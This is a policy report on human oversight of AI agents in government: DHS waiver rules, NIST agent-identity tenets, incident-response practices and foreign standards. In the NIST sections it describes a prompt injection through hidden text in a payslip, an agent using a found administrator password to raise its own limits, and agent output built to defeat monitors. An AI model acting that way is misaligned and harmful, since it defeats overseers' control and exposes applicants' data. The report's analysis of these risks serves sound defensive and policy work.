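DHS's revised policy narrows the human oversight requirement. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that DHS previously required oversight for AI that affected safety or rights, and for AI used in significant or final agency decisions or actions. It now requires oversight for high-impact uses, a term whose definition refers to M-25-21. DHS could now argue that a tool used in a final decision needs no oversight because the official reached her own view. The old wording required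 oversight regardless of how much the official relied on the tool.

DHS kept a rule more specific than anything in M-25-21. Its staff may not rely on AI output as the sole basis for an arrest, search, seizure, civil enforcement penalty or denial of government benefits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, part of DHS, therefore couldn't let an agent refuse disaster aid by itself. But the rule doesn't mention approvals, and it's unclear whether it would cover an application that lapsed after a deadline set by the agent.

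DHS's "sole basis" test is also weaker than OPM's. If an officer glances at an agent's recommendation and agrees, DHS could say that the AI wasn't the sole basis because a person took part. Kupor would call the officer's agreement ratification. The DHS rule could also be read strictly to reach the same result, on the grounds that an officer who adds no reasons of her own has relied solely on the AI.

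The revision also lets the department's CAIO waive any requirement of the directive, "including prohibited uses". According to MeriTalk, the CAIO must coordinate with relevant officials, consider the circumstances and document the technical and operational reasons. A waiver can't override law, regulation or government-wide policy, so the minimum practices in M-25-21 would still apply unless the CAIO also used that memorandum's waiver procedure. The waiver power therefore mainly affects rules that DHS added, such as the ban on sole reliance. The CAIO could apparently let an AI agent deny benefits on its own, unless another law required an officer to decide.

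Critics object mainly to the lack of checks on this waiver power. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of CDT says that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He points out that waivers need no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, require no notice to Congress or the public, and have no expiration date. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts that the requirement of consistency with other policies will restrain anyone, because she expects that any competent CAIO could write a justification explaining away a conflict.

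The only official response in FedScoop's report came from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS. Asked about a $125 million contract for services that would enable monitoring of a million people, an ICE spokesperson said the agency would assess any use of AI under the contract for consistency with the directive. That doesn't answer the critics, because the spokesperson didn't address the CAIO's power to waive the relevant part of the directive.

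Some power to make exceptions is normal, and M-25-21 also allows waivers. But DHS could have applied OMB's conditions, such as annual recertification and published summaries, to waivers of its own rules, with exceptions for classified uses. That would have met several of the critics' objections with little extra burden.

### What the inventories show about agents and oversight

Agencies must also publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, which ought to be the best evidence of how they supervise agents. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) includes a field for the type of AI, and agentic AI is one of the categories in the 2025 inventories, so a researcher could count the uses that agencies classify as agentic.

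That count would still leave it unclear how many AI agents the government runs. OMB lets agencies report 20 common kinds of commercial AI collectively, including software that books travel, manages help-desk tickets and generates code. Vendors may build any of these as agents, but the inventory would list only the general kind of use. Agencies can also withhold some uses from the public inventory, and the Defense Department and intelligence agencies don't have to submit inventories at all.

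Some evidence suggests that many employees still don't have AI agents. Amy Gleason heads the U.S. DOGE Service, a White House technology unit, and also works at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services. In November 2026, she said that staff there and at the Department of Health and Human Services could use AI models in a browser to compare and analyze documents but lacked agent capabilities, according to MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services*. This is one official's account of the tools staff have, so it doesn't rule out agents elsewhere in those organizations.

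The inventories contain even less information about oversight. For a deployed high-impact use, OMB asks about the other six minimum practices and whether the AI has a fail-safe. Most of these questions are multiple choice. OMB does not ask who oversees the system, what that person can see, or whether they approve actions in advance, so an agency could answer every question truthfully without describing its human oversight.

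Even these answers can disappear when an agency changes a label. DHS listed more than 200 AI uses in January 2026 and relied heavily on determinations that presumed high-impact uses were not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. In July it published an update showing more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes several changes to individual entries:

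- Customs and Border Protection decided that a mobile identity tool for travelers was not high-impact. It gave no reason and deleted its earlier answers on risk management.
- ICE moved a license-plate reader back to pilot status and removed its answers too, although the inventory gave September 2025 as the date it became operational.
- The Transportation Security Administration raised a screening tool called Answer Engine to high-impact and described its safeguards, but said that an appeal process was not applicable.
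- DHS decided that a visa database with facial recognition was not high-impact because it works as an advanced search function and its output isn't a principal basis for any decision.

DHS did give a reason for the visa database, that it is a search function, but OPM's test would require a different one. DHS's reason describes the software, whereas Kupor asks what justifies the decision in practice. If an officer checks a suggested match against the source documents, the officer's review may supply the justification, but if the officer treats the match as proof of fraud, the justification comes from the database.

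ICE's résumé-screening tool shows how classifications can differ. ICE deployed it in January 2026, labeled it high-impact and retired it by July. In August OPM advised that résumé screening is generally not high-impact when an official independently reviews the record. The two positions may be compatible, because ICE's officials may have relied on the tool more heavily than OPM's conditions allow. The inventory doesn't describe their review, so outsiders can't tell whether they did.

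Agency policies offer some further clues. The Interior Department's generative AI policy (2026) requires staff to validate the accuracy of outputs "with human oversight". This makes sense for a drafted memo, but it doesn't cover the actions an agent takes before producing an output. The Transportation Department's policy (DOT, 2026) commits the department to "human-centered AI", meaning AI development that prioritizes human needs, values and capabilities. This broad aim for developers wouldn't tell a supervisor when to intervene.

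### America.gov and people's own agents

The order establishing America.gov, signed on 29 September 2026, raises a different oversight question because the site's AI is meant to help the public rather than officials. According to The National Law Review, the order covers online services with more than 100,000 users a year and allows transactions only where they are authorized and technically available. It excludes tax filing, the military and the intelligence agencies, but OMB can add or remove services.

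At launch, America.gov only answered questions and directed people to services. MeriTalk's *Trump Launches AI-Powered America.gov Platform* reports that the White House expected to add transactions later in 2026, while Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* gives 2027 as the date for such features. Gleason said later steps would let users sign in, have the site perform work for them and follow their progress on a dashboard.

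The National Law Review reports that the order requires any AI used for the site to be "accurate, reliable, and transparent". The order also keeps telephone, mail and in-person services open, so people can avoid the AI, and leaves agencies responsible for their own records and legal duties. These safeguards help, but they don't establish when a person must review what the AI does. OMB's instructions to agencies, due by 28 December 2026, could address this.

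If America.gov starts submitting applications, the person in the loop may be the applicant. The site could show her a completed Medicare form and ask her to confirm it, which would be an approval gate. She knows her circumstances better than any caseworker, but she may not know which answer affects her eligibility. M-25-21 requires agencies to train the people who operate high-impact AI, and they can't train the whole public, so it seems unreasonable to treat her confirmation as the agency's oversight.

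People may also use their own agents to deal with the government. Gleason said that hers had found out why the District of Columbia was delaying a tax refund, uploaded the missing utility bill and followed up by phone. She asked how users could limit such an agent's authority, revoke its access and keep track of the tools they had authorized. If users give an agent their login, it may be able to do everything they can, even if they wanted help with only one task. Gleason also suggested that agencies measure whether a service passes cases to a human when it should.

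More requests could also weaken the later review. FedScoop's *For America.gov, the front door is only as good as the back*, a commentary, warns that the site will send agencies more work and points to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests. These rose 13.7% in fiscal 2025 to a record 1.7 million, while the main agencies handling them lost 16% of their full-time FOIA staff and their backlogs grew 27%. America.gov didn't cause that increase, and benefits claims may not follow the same pattern. If they do, caseworkers will have less time for each file, and the independent review that OPM describes could easily become routine approval.

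### The military precedent

The Defense Department has worked with a similarly vague phrase since 2012, when its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first required "appropriate levels of human judgment." The 2023 version doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every attack. The United States has argued in United Nations talks that no single level of human judgment suits every situation.

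The directive instead gives the phrase meaning through requirements for how the weapon is designed, tested and approved. An autonomous weapon, meaning one that can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, must work as expected in realistic tests. It must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. Operators need controls they can understand, clear information about the system's status and procedures for switching functions on and off.

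Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The reviewers include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Some systems are exempt, such as supervised defenses against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

Much of this would make sense for the benefits agent. The office could set limits on money, data and time, and require the agent to stop or refer a case when it reaches a limit. It could also test the agent on realistic applications, including incomplete and contradictory ones, and ensure that supervisors know how to halt it. These requirements are more useful than the word "appropriate", and they don't depend on a person approving each action.

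The senior reviews are harder to copy. The military develops relatively few autonomous weapons, often over several years, whereas an agency might configure dozens of agents in a month, too many for three senior officials to examine. An agency could reserve such reviews for agents that can refuse benefits, move large sums or make changes that are difficult to reverse. Even the military's reviewers have no numerical standard and use their own judgment to decide whether the level of human control is appropriate.

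### Are these practices converging?

Agencies are moving toward agreement on when oversight is required. DHS replaced its own trigger with M-25-21's definition of high-impact AI, OPM explained how to apply that definition to hiring, and OMB asks agencies to classify their uses the same way in its inventory. Agencies also agree to some extent that adverse decisions need the most care. OPM emphasizes results that would remove an applicant from consideration, and DHS forbids staff from relying solely on AI to deny benefits.

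Agencies agree much less on what the overseer must do. OPM expects an official to examine the full record, Interior asks for a check on accuracy, and the DHS rule on sole reliance could permit a much lighter review. Officials at the Department of Agriculture and Customs and Border Protection have also disagreed publicly about whether a person must always be in the loop. Some of these differences may be justified because the agencies do different work, but M-25-21 doesn't give them a common way to explain the differences.

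The common definition also encourages agencies to document that a person made the decision, without necessarily testing whether the review catches mistakes. Under OPM's reading, an agency that documents independent review can avoid the high-impact category and all seven minimum practices. FedScoop reports that several agencies have used similar reasoning in their inventories, concluding that a tool isn't high-impact if it doesn't make the decision directly.

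That argument becomes harder to make as agents act more independently. If the benefits agent pays claims without approval, the office can't plausibly say that an official adopted each payment. It would have to treat the agent as high-impact and decide what suitable oversight requires, without further guidance from OPM's memorandum. The military directive comes closer to an answer, but it doesn't apply to civilian benefits.

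## What have NIST and other standards bodies written about agents?

The Pentagon's directive uses technical requirements to give a vague phrase meaning, and civilian agencies can now find similar material on AI agents. In 2026, NIST and several security agencies published advice on how to identify an agent, limit what it can access, record what it does and shut it down. The advice is voluntary, although OMB or a contract could make parts of it binding. Most of it concerns the software around the agent, with little about the caseworker who reviews the agent's work.

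### NIST's agent initiative and its overlays

NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026 to support secure agents that can work across different systems. The NIST center now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is in charge. It began by requesting comments on agent security by 9 March and announcing listening sessions on what keeps organizations from adopting AI, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

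The replies give a good idea of what security specialists want. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the most frequent requests were for:

- an overlay or profile written for agents
- a layer of software that enforces fixed rules
- separate identities for agents, with narrow credentials
- least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs
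- monitoring while the agent runs, with a way to undo its actions
- human oversight that increases with risk
- standard methods of evaluation

Only one of the seven is about people.

An overlay adapts NIST's general catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, to one kind of system. Federal agencies already use the catalog to secure their information systems, so an agent overlay would fit into work the benefits office has to do anyway. In August 2025 NIST proposed separate overlays for single-agent and multi-agent systems. If the office runs one agent, it has to control what that agent can access, and when an intake agent passes cases to a payment agent, the office must also control what the intake agent can get the payment agent to do.

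Neither overlay was available in March 2026, when commenters were still asking for one. In November, NIST was planning to update its cybersecurity guidance and issue new recommendations on agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Neither overlay appears to have been published in final form by early December, and the wider initiative has so far produced consultations and principles but no finished standard.

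### The ten tenets for agent identity

Work on agent identity is further along. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The project belongs to NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds working examples of security technology with companies. The paper drew more than 600 responses.

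*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October with ten principles. Three NIST staff members and a colleague from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, wrote the blog post. It is not binding, but the project serves agencies that deploy agents, so its audience includes the benefits office. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes the principles as a starting blueprint that organizations should apply according to the risk of an agent's transactions, its environment, and the data and tools it can use.

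**An accountable identity.** Under the tenets, every agent has its own identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for, and the agency can trace it to whoever launched it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August post that led up to the tenets, describes letting an agent log in as a human user as a common pattern, and warns that it leaves nobody able to tell who did what. If the benefits agent used a caseworker's password to close a case, the log would show that she closed it, whereas if the agent used its own credentials, the log would show that it closed the case on her authority.

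That is an improvement, but it establishes only whom the agent was acting for. An office could keep accurate identity records for 40 agents registered under one supervisor who does not know what the agents are doing.

**Minimal, temporary and revocable access.** Many early agents carry a fixed key that opens a whole service and works for anyone who gets hold of it. NIST staff would replace such keys with short-lived credentials for a narrow purpose. In the benefits office, this might work as follows:

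1. When a case opens, the office's software issues the agent a credential that covers one applicant and expires after 20 minutes.
2. The agent asks for a wage record. The wage database checks that the credential covers that applicant and that type of record, and then replies.
3. The agent tries to change the applicant's bank details. The request fails because the credential does not include that permission.
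4. A supervisor sees something odd and revokes the credential. Every later request fails, whatever the agent is trying to do.

The last step lets the supervisor stop the agent without its cooperation. But stopping the agent doesn't recall a payment or suspend the applicant's deadline, so this step is only part of a safe stop.

**Rules outside the model.** The tenets separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST holds that "guardrails alone are insufficient," where guardrails are the training and filters that steer a model's behavior. A separate program should decide whether to allow each request, and it should be deterministic, so that the same request under the same rules always gets the same answer.

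NIST wants to guard against the "confused deputy," a program with legitimate powers that an outsider tricks into misusing them. Suppose an applicant uploads a payslip containing hidden text that tells the agent to fetch a neighbor's wage record. The model may well follow that instruction. But the database will reject the request if it must state whose case it serves, the credential covers only that case, and a separate program checks the request against the credential. Biometric Update reports that stopping such an attack takes several of the tenets together.

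Under the tenets, people step in for higher-stakes actions but don't have to approve everything. In the August post, NIST staff explain why by comparing an agent's constant permission requests to an attack in which criminals flood someone with login requests until she approves one to make them stop. Users of "overly chatty" agents learn to click "allow" to keep the work moving, so their approvals prove very little about who authorized what.

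Another risk is that an agent that can ask its user for help could also ask for her password and use it to impersonate her. One remedy under development is a "flight plan," a set of actions that a person approves beforehand. This would reduce interruptions but leave the details of each query unreviewed.

NIST staff concede that "standards may not exist to govern this challenge." The tenets don't set a threshold, so the benefits office would still have to decide whether a $500 payment or a $5,000 one needs a caseworker. The approvals in the August post are also mostly about access, such as whether the agent may use a new data source. A caseworker who grants access to the wage database has not considered whether the applicant qualifies. M-25-21's oversight clause is surely meant to cover both decisions.

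**Tamper-evident records.** Finally, the tenets call for a record of the agent's actions that the agent can't alter and that reveals any tampering. One common method is to store a short code with each entry, computed from that entry and the one before it. If anyone later changes an entry, the codes stop matching.

Two industry coalitions had asked NIST for something similar. Kotz, who presents their comments, writes that organizations must be able to reconstruct events and assign responsibility when an agent fails, and that records should distinguish what a person intended from what the agent did. In the benefits office, a good log could show that a caseworker approved a payment of $900 and the agent sent $9,000. It could also show that she approved the payment four seconds after the case appeared on her screen, but not what she understood in that time.

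NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote the post, said that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when his center starts such a project, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. The project should produce a practice guide with example systems that an agency could copy. The February plan left out external agents from untrusted sources, as Hogan Lovells, another law firm, notes, but NIST has since added consumer uses, so the project may help with agents like the one Amy Gleason used to pursue her tax refund.

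### The incident practices of October 2026

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for when an agent does something it shouldn't. The practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies add that they "may also apply to deployers of such SI agents." A benefits office that deploys an agent is therefore at most a secondary audience, and its agent may not be capable enough for the practices to apply.

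The document introduces the term "SI control incident." Such an incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions without instruction and thereby compromises the explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures that its operator set to define the task or ensure human oversight. A near-miss falls short of an incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Under this definition, human oversight is something an agent can violate. If the benefits agent found an unused administrator password and raised its own payment limit, that would be a control incident. The agencies' own examples include unauthorized financial transactions and unauthorized contact with outsiders.

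The attack using hidden text in the payslip would not count as a control incident, even if the agent did the same damage, because the agencies treat an action that results from an attacker's instructions as "instructed." The distinction has some logic, since a control incident starts with the agent, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a system or its data, and agencies already have procedures for cybersecurity incidents. But a supervisor who sees an unexpected payment won't know at first which kind of incident it is, and she needs to stop the payment either way.

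A more serious gap for oversight is that ordinary mistakes probably don't count as control incidents, though they are the errors benefits applicants have most reason to worry about. The agent might misread a wage record and refuse a claim that it had authority to refuse, or write to an old address and cause a case to lapse. In doing so, it would break no limit and evade no supervisor.

#### What the practices involve

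The ten practices cover five stages: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. For the preparation stage, the agencies advise operators to give the agent clear instructions about its task and limits, restrict its network access to an approved list, and build ways to block or terminate it quickly. They also advise operators to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities," and to run drills and test the controls before relying on them.

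According to the National Law Review, the detection practices call for operators to monitor the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the network. Operators should also plant decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area, and keep the agent away from the monitoring system and the logs. The practices include testing the monitors, since an agent's output might contain something designed to defeat them.

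When an incident occurs, software automatically shuts down the affected run, and the operator pauses similar agents and revokes any credentials the agent obtained. Investigators need time-stamped logs detailed enough to reconstruct the agent's steps, and these should include refused requests as well as allowed ones. In the benefits office, a string of refused attempts to change bank details could be the first sign of trouble, even if no money had moved.

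People are involved mainly before and after an incident. Leaders should find the risk acceptable before a deployment starts or resumes. People should verify key facts in an investigation. Before a restart, the operator should confirm that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it, and document the decision and the remaining risk. The last three practices cover telling affected parties, the government and the public.

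This is much more useful than M-25-21's provision for a fail-safe "when practicable." A benefits office could use the shutdown and restart procedures almost unchanged.

Ariel Parnes (2026), an executive at a security company, objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices concentrate on AI laboratories, neglect identity and leave out prompt injection, the technique used in the payslip example. He has a commercial interest in finding gaps, but he is right about the focus on AI laboratories and the omission of prompt injection. His objection about identity is weaker, because the practices include least privilege and the revocation of credentials, and NIST published the identity tenets eleven days later. An agency would do better to read the two documents together.

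Even then, some of the necessary technology may be missing. More than 400 participants discussed how to handle AI incidents at a NIST workshop in May, and NIST published a report in November. According to ExecutiveGov, participants found that conventional monitoring may miss a change in a model's behavior or an unauthorized action by an agent. Isolating one computer may not contain an agent that has access to many services. Investigators may struggle to reproduce an incident, because a model can respond differently to the same situation. These are participants' views rather than NIST requirements, but they suggest that a benefits office's existing security tools may not be enough.

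### The joint guidance on adopting agents

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* with the NSA and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. MeriTalk reports that the guidance is for developers, vendors and operators, a group that would include a government office running an agent.

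Its main advice is that organizations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, and should plan deployments by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains." TinyFish, a technology company that quotes this passage, interprets it as advice to design for recovery because nobody can yet certify that an agent will behave correctly.

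The principle suggests that caseworkers should spend more of their time on actions that are hard to reverse, although this is an inference and not a rule in the guidance. The benefits office can easily correct a wrong entry in a draft case file, but a payment is harder to recover, particularly from someone who has spent it on rent. The office could let the agent edit drafts freely and hold its payments for a day so that someone can cancel them. It could also make a lapsed application reversible by reopening the case automatically if the applicant replies late.

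The principle also bears on the staff cuts that led Rudolf Rojas to call a constant human in the loop untenable. In the joint guidance, the agencies rank efficiency gains such as saving labor below containing risk. An office with too few people to review its agent would therefore have a reason to give the agent less to do, or only work that the office can undo.

### International and European standards

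Unlike these American documents, ISO/IEC 42105 is mainly about human oversight of AI systems. This guidance, from the two main international standards organizations, was still in draft in 2025. Because it is guidance, it would contain no requirements that an auditor could certify against, but it could establish shared meanings for loosely used terms such as "human in the loop."

European standards are more closely tied to law. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and the European Commission asked the standards organizations CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards on human oversight and other subjects. Once the Commission formally recognizes such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement.

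That arrangement creates pressure to write precise standards, because companies will want to know exactly what they must do to earn the presumption. The process has also been slow, and CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025. A standard for providers can ensure that a system has a usable stop control and displays the right information, but it has less influence over whether a benefits office gives its caseworkers enough time to use them.

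Industry groups are working on narrower technical questions. The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for digital identity, has studied the identity problems of AI since 2025 and sent NIST its views on agent security (*OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security*, 2026). Its work will probably help an agency establish which agent made a request, but showing whether a person read an applicant's file will require a different standard.

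### How much of the gap do these texts fill?

M-25-21 leaves the benefits office with seven questions to settle. The tenets and the incident practices answer some of them well.

| Question | What the NIST tenets and the incident practices offer |
|---|---|
| Which actions need a person? | More involvement as the stakes rise, with no thresholds |
| When must the person act? | Leaders before a start or restart; no rule for individual decisions |
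| What must the person see? | Detailed logs for investigators; no specification for a reviewer's screen |
| How competent must they be? | Drills for responding to incidents; no measure of knowledge of the work |
| How much time do they need? | A warning about consent fatigue, without a limit on requests or cases |
| What can they stop? | Single runs, similar agents and credentials, with conditions for restarting |
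| What proves that it worked? | Tests of controls and monitors; no test of how often reviewers catch errors |

The answers are strongest on tasks that software performs and weakest on the competence, time and information a caseworker needs to spot a bad decision.

One objection is that security bodies have therefore defined oversight too narrowly. A reader who commented on NIST's August post pointed out that permissions control what an agent can reach, but not what it does with that access. The benefits agent needs permission to refuse claims if that is its job, and it can then refuse the wrong ones without breaking any access rule. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, took a broader approach in its *NIST RFI Response*, which draws on legal and institutional ways of keeping appropriate human control as well as technical ones.

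The case for the narrow approach is that an agency can test it. An engineer can tell the benefits agent to pay $10,000 when its limit is $500 and see whether the payment system blocks the payment. If the rule is deterministic and nobody changes it, the system should block the same request next month. A caseworker, by contrast, may catch an error one day and miss an identical one later that week. A standard that required her to exercise "meaningful" judgment would give an auditor nothing to check and the office little more guidance than M-25-21 does.

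This is a good reason to start with technical controls, and the caseworker needs them too. She can't review an agent that leaves no reliable record, or stop one that holds a permanent key to the payment system.

Human review can be tested too, not only technical controls. An office could plant known errors among real cases and count how many its reviewers catch. The result would be less certain than a software test. Someone who misses 10% of errors still has about a 4% chance of catching all of 30 planted ones (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), so the office would need to use a reasonable number of cases and repeat the test. It would still learn far more than from a signature or a training certificate.

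NIST, the NSA and CISA already advise operators to test their own software monitors by attacking them. NIST could extend that advice to testing human reviewers without becoming an expert in benefits law. The benefits agency could decide what counts as an error and how many missed errors it can tolerate, and NIST could specify how to run the test and report the result. This is close to NIST's traditional measurement work, and it would address a weakness that better credentials and logs can't fix.

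## What have other governments required of their agencies?

Since July 2026, Oklahoma's state agencies have had to follow a standard written for AI agents that lists which actions require human approval. Neither M-25-21 nor NIST's tenets specify which of an agent's actions need a person. Canada has tied human involvement to the impact of a decision since before agents were common. Australia and Singapore have published guidance on agents. The European Union has a law that requires human oversight of high-risk AI, but those requirements don't apply yet.

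Under Canada's rules, an AI agent handling benefits claims could sometimes refuse a claim by itself, while under Oklahoma's it couldn't even approve one by itself.

### Oklahoma's action authority envelope

The State of Oklahoma's *Use of AI Agents and Agentic Systems Standard* took effect on 30 July 2026. It covers every agent that a state agency buys, builds, pilots or uses, so pilots get no exemption of the kind in M-25-21. Its main device is the "action authority envelope", a written grant of power to a particular agent. The envelope has to define:

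- the agent's approved level of autonomy
- the types of action it may take
- the business rules it must follow
- thresholds, which could include a maximum payment
- the systems it may use
- the data it may access
- the conditions under which it must escalate to a person
- the actions that need further approval before the agent carries them out

The envelope is a set of limits on an agent's authority, and a named person is responsible for it. An official called the Authorized Agent Action Approver approves the envelope but doesn't have to approve each action unless a law, a policy, the agent's risk classification or the envelope itself requires it.

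For an agent like the one in the benefits office, the approval process would run as follows:

1. The agency writes down the agent's purpose, its permitted actions, which of them need human approval, how far each can be reversed and how staff can disable the agent. It also names a sponsor, the employee who answers for the agent.
2. The state's chief information officer (CIO) classifies the agent from 0 to 5 by the most autonomy it may exercise. The CIO looks at what the agent can do as configured and disregards the vendor's own label.
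3. Officials approve it according to that level. An agent that only searches or recommends (levels 0 and 1) needs the program's business owner. One that prepares actions for a person to approve (level 2) also needs a technical owner. From level 3, where the agent carries out actions itself, an agency executive and the CIO must approve it too.
4. The agency enters any agent at level 3 or above in a statewide registry before deployment, and reports changes within five business days.
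5. A material change, such as a new model or data source, starts a new review.

The benefits agent would be at least level 3, and probably level 4, because it coordinates steps across several systems. Agencies already running such agents were given 90 days, until 28 October 2026, to register them and assign sponsors, or else suspend them. An agency must also suspend an agent if its sponsor leaves and nobody clearly owns it, which an office could easily forget to do.

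The standard is less clear about who the approver should be. It doesn't require the approver to be independent of the sponsor, so a manager with a backlog could conceivably be both. The CIO would still have to approve an agent at level 3 or above.

An envelope also can't give an agent legal power that the agency lacks. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules an organization writes for its own agent can determine what the agent can access but don't settle the authority under which it acts. For example, if a statute requires an officer to decide benefit claims, the agency can't transfer that decision to an agent by signing an envelope.

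### Which actions need a person

Oklahoma requires human approval before an agent may:

- make or materially influence a legally binding decision
- affect eligibility for benefits, services, licenses or jobs, or affect enforcement or public safety
- commit state money or resources
- approve a payment or other financial transaction
- change official government records
- send communications outside government on the state's behalf
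- start a procurement
- create, change or disable user accounts
- put code or configuration changes into live systems
- use or send sensitive data beyond an approved purpose

This is much clearer than "suitable" oversight, and it handles one difficult case well. If the benefits agent sets a deadline and an application lapses, the office can't easily deny that the agent affected someone's eligibility.

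It's harder to tell whether a person must approve each action separately. The State of Oklahoma lets agents perform "pre-approved actions" within their envelopes, and its examples for level 3 include updating approved records and sending approved communications. An agency could therefore argue that a person who approves the envelope has also given the required approval for routine letters. That argument doesn't work for benefits or payments, because a separate section of the standard bars agents from approving them independently. The most likely reading is that the agent could send a standard request for payslips on its own, but a caseworker would have to approve every claim and every payment.

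If the CIO reads the list more strictly, a person would have to approve every letter and every change to a case file, which would risk the approval fatigue that NIST staff warn about.

Canada starts from the decision rather than the action. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must assess any system that makes or helps to make an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The department fills in a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The score places the system at one of four levels, each with its own rule on human involvement:

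- **Level I:** little or no impact, usually brief and reversible. The system may decide without direct human involvement.
- **Level II:** moderate impact, probably short-term and reversible. The system may still decide without direct human involvement.
- **Level III:** high impact, often ongoing and difficult to reverse. The process must have specific points where people intervene, and a person must make the final decision. The deputy head, who runs the department, must approve the system before it operates.
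- **Level IV:** very high impact, often irreversible and perpetual. The human role is the same as at level III, but the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve the system.

Training requirements also rise with the level, from none at level I to recurring courses at level IV, with a way to verify that staff completed them. These rules come from the April 2023 version of the directive. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed amendments, so the current wording may differ.

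A benefits agent could plausibly fall at level II if it handles a small one-off grant, and at level III if it handles the monthly income someone lives on. At level II, the directive would let it refuse claims with no person involved. The level depends on a questionnaire that the department completes itself, though it must publish the results.

The levels have another weakness for agents because each applies to a whole system. Level III requires a person to make the final decision, but the department still has to choose where people intervene before that. If it chooses badly, the caseworker may be relying on a file that already contains the agent's errors.

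In a separate guide on agents, the Government of Canada advises departments to build in a human check whenever an agent's action would change something in a system, for example by sending, approving, spending or updating a record. It makes an exception if the expected impact is "demonstrably low" and the action is "trivially reversible". Under that advice, a person would confirm even a small grant payment. But the guide doesn't have the directive's force, so a department could follow the directive alone and let the agent pay the grant without a person's confirmation.

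Australia leaves more of the choice to agencies. In *Whole of AI lifecycle*, the first set of criteria in its guidance on AI agents, the Digital Transformation Agency accepts either a human in the loop or a human on the loop. It suggests that people be able to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions but doesn't list those actions.

Singapore's list is broader but adds a useful category, atypical actions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital regulator, IMDA, advises organizations to require approval for these as well as for high-stakes and irreversible actions. One of its examples is a delivery agent that picks a route twice as long as the median. Similarly, a benefits office could hold a payment that was within the agent's limit but three times the usual amount for that type of claim. A fixed list of actions would miss this because the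 payment is permitted and only its amount is unusual.

### What brings an agent under the rules

Canada's directive applies to many systems that could fall outside the high-impact category in M-25-21. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers partial automation even when an officer makes the final decision, and even software that only gives the officer a summary. It also covers pilots that contribute to decisions about real people.

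The directive binds about 97 federal institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces or national security systems. It does not cover clerical work, such as checking that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field, or the use of fixed legal rules that need no judgment, such as a minimum age. An agent that noticed a second employer and asked for payslips would probably be covered, because it would be making a judgment that a caseworker would otherwise make.

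Covering more systems doesn't mean requiring more human involvement, because many of them will be at level I or II. The department must still assess them, which seems better than M-25-21's all-or-nothing "principal basis" test.

### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

Australia's guidance gives shutdown and rollback more attention. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*, published in June 2026, consists of numbered criteria. These are the ones that matter most for oversight:

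- **AGT.1.1:** agencies must make a person accountable for decisions that result from agents.
- **AGT.1.2:** agencies must keep a human in or on the loop.
- **AGT.3.4:** agencies must design fail-safes. Examples include automatic rollback, which restores an earlier state, and kill switches, which halt the agent.
- **AGT.3.6:** agencies should define decision points, with escalation, human review and audit records, so that an agent can't bypass approvals.
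- **AGT.8.1:** agencies must continuously monitor each agent and its interactions with its surroundings.
- **AGT.8.2:** agencies should set up a "control tower", a central place to monitor all their agents.
- **Criterion 147:** agencies must securely shut down agents they retire, and deal with the agents' memory, tools and logs.

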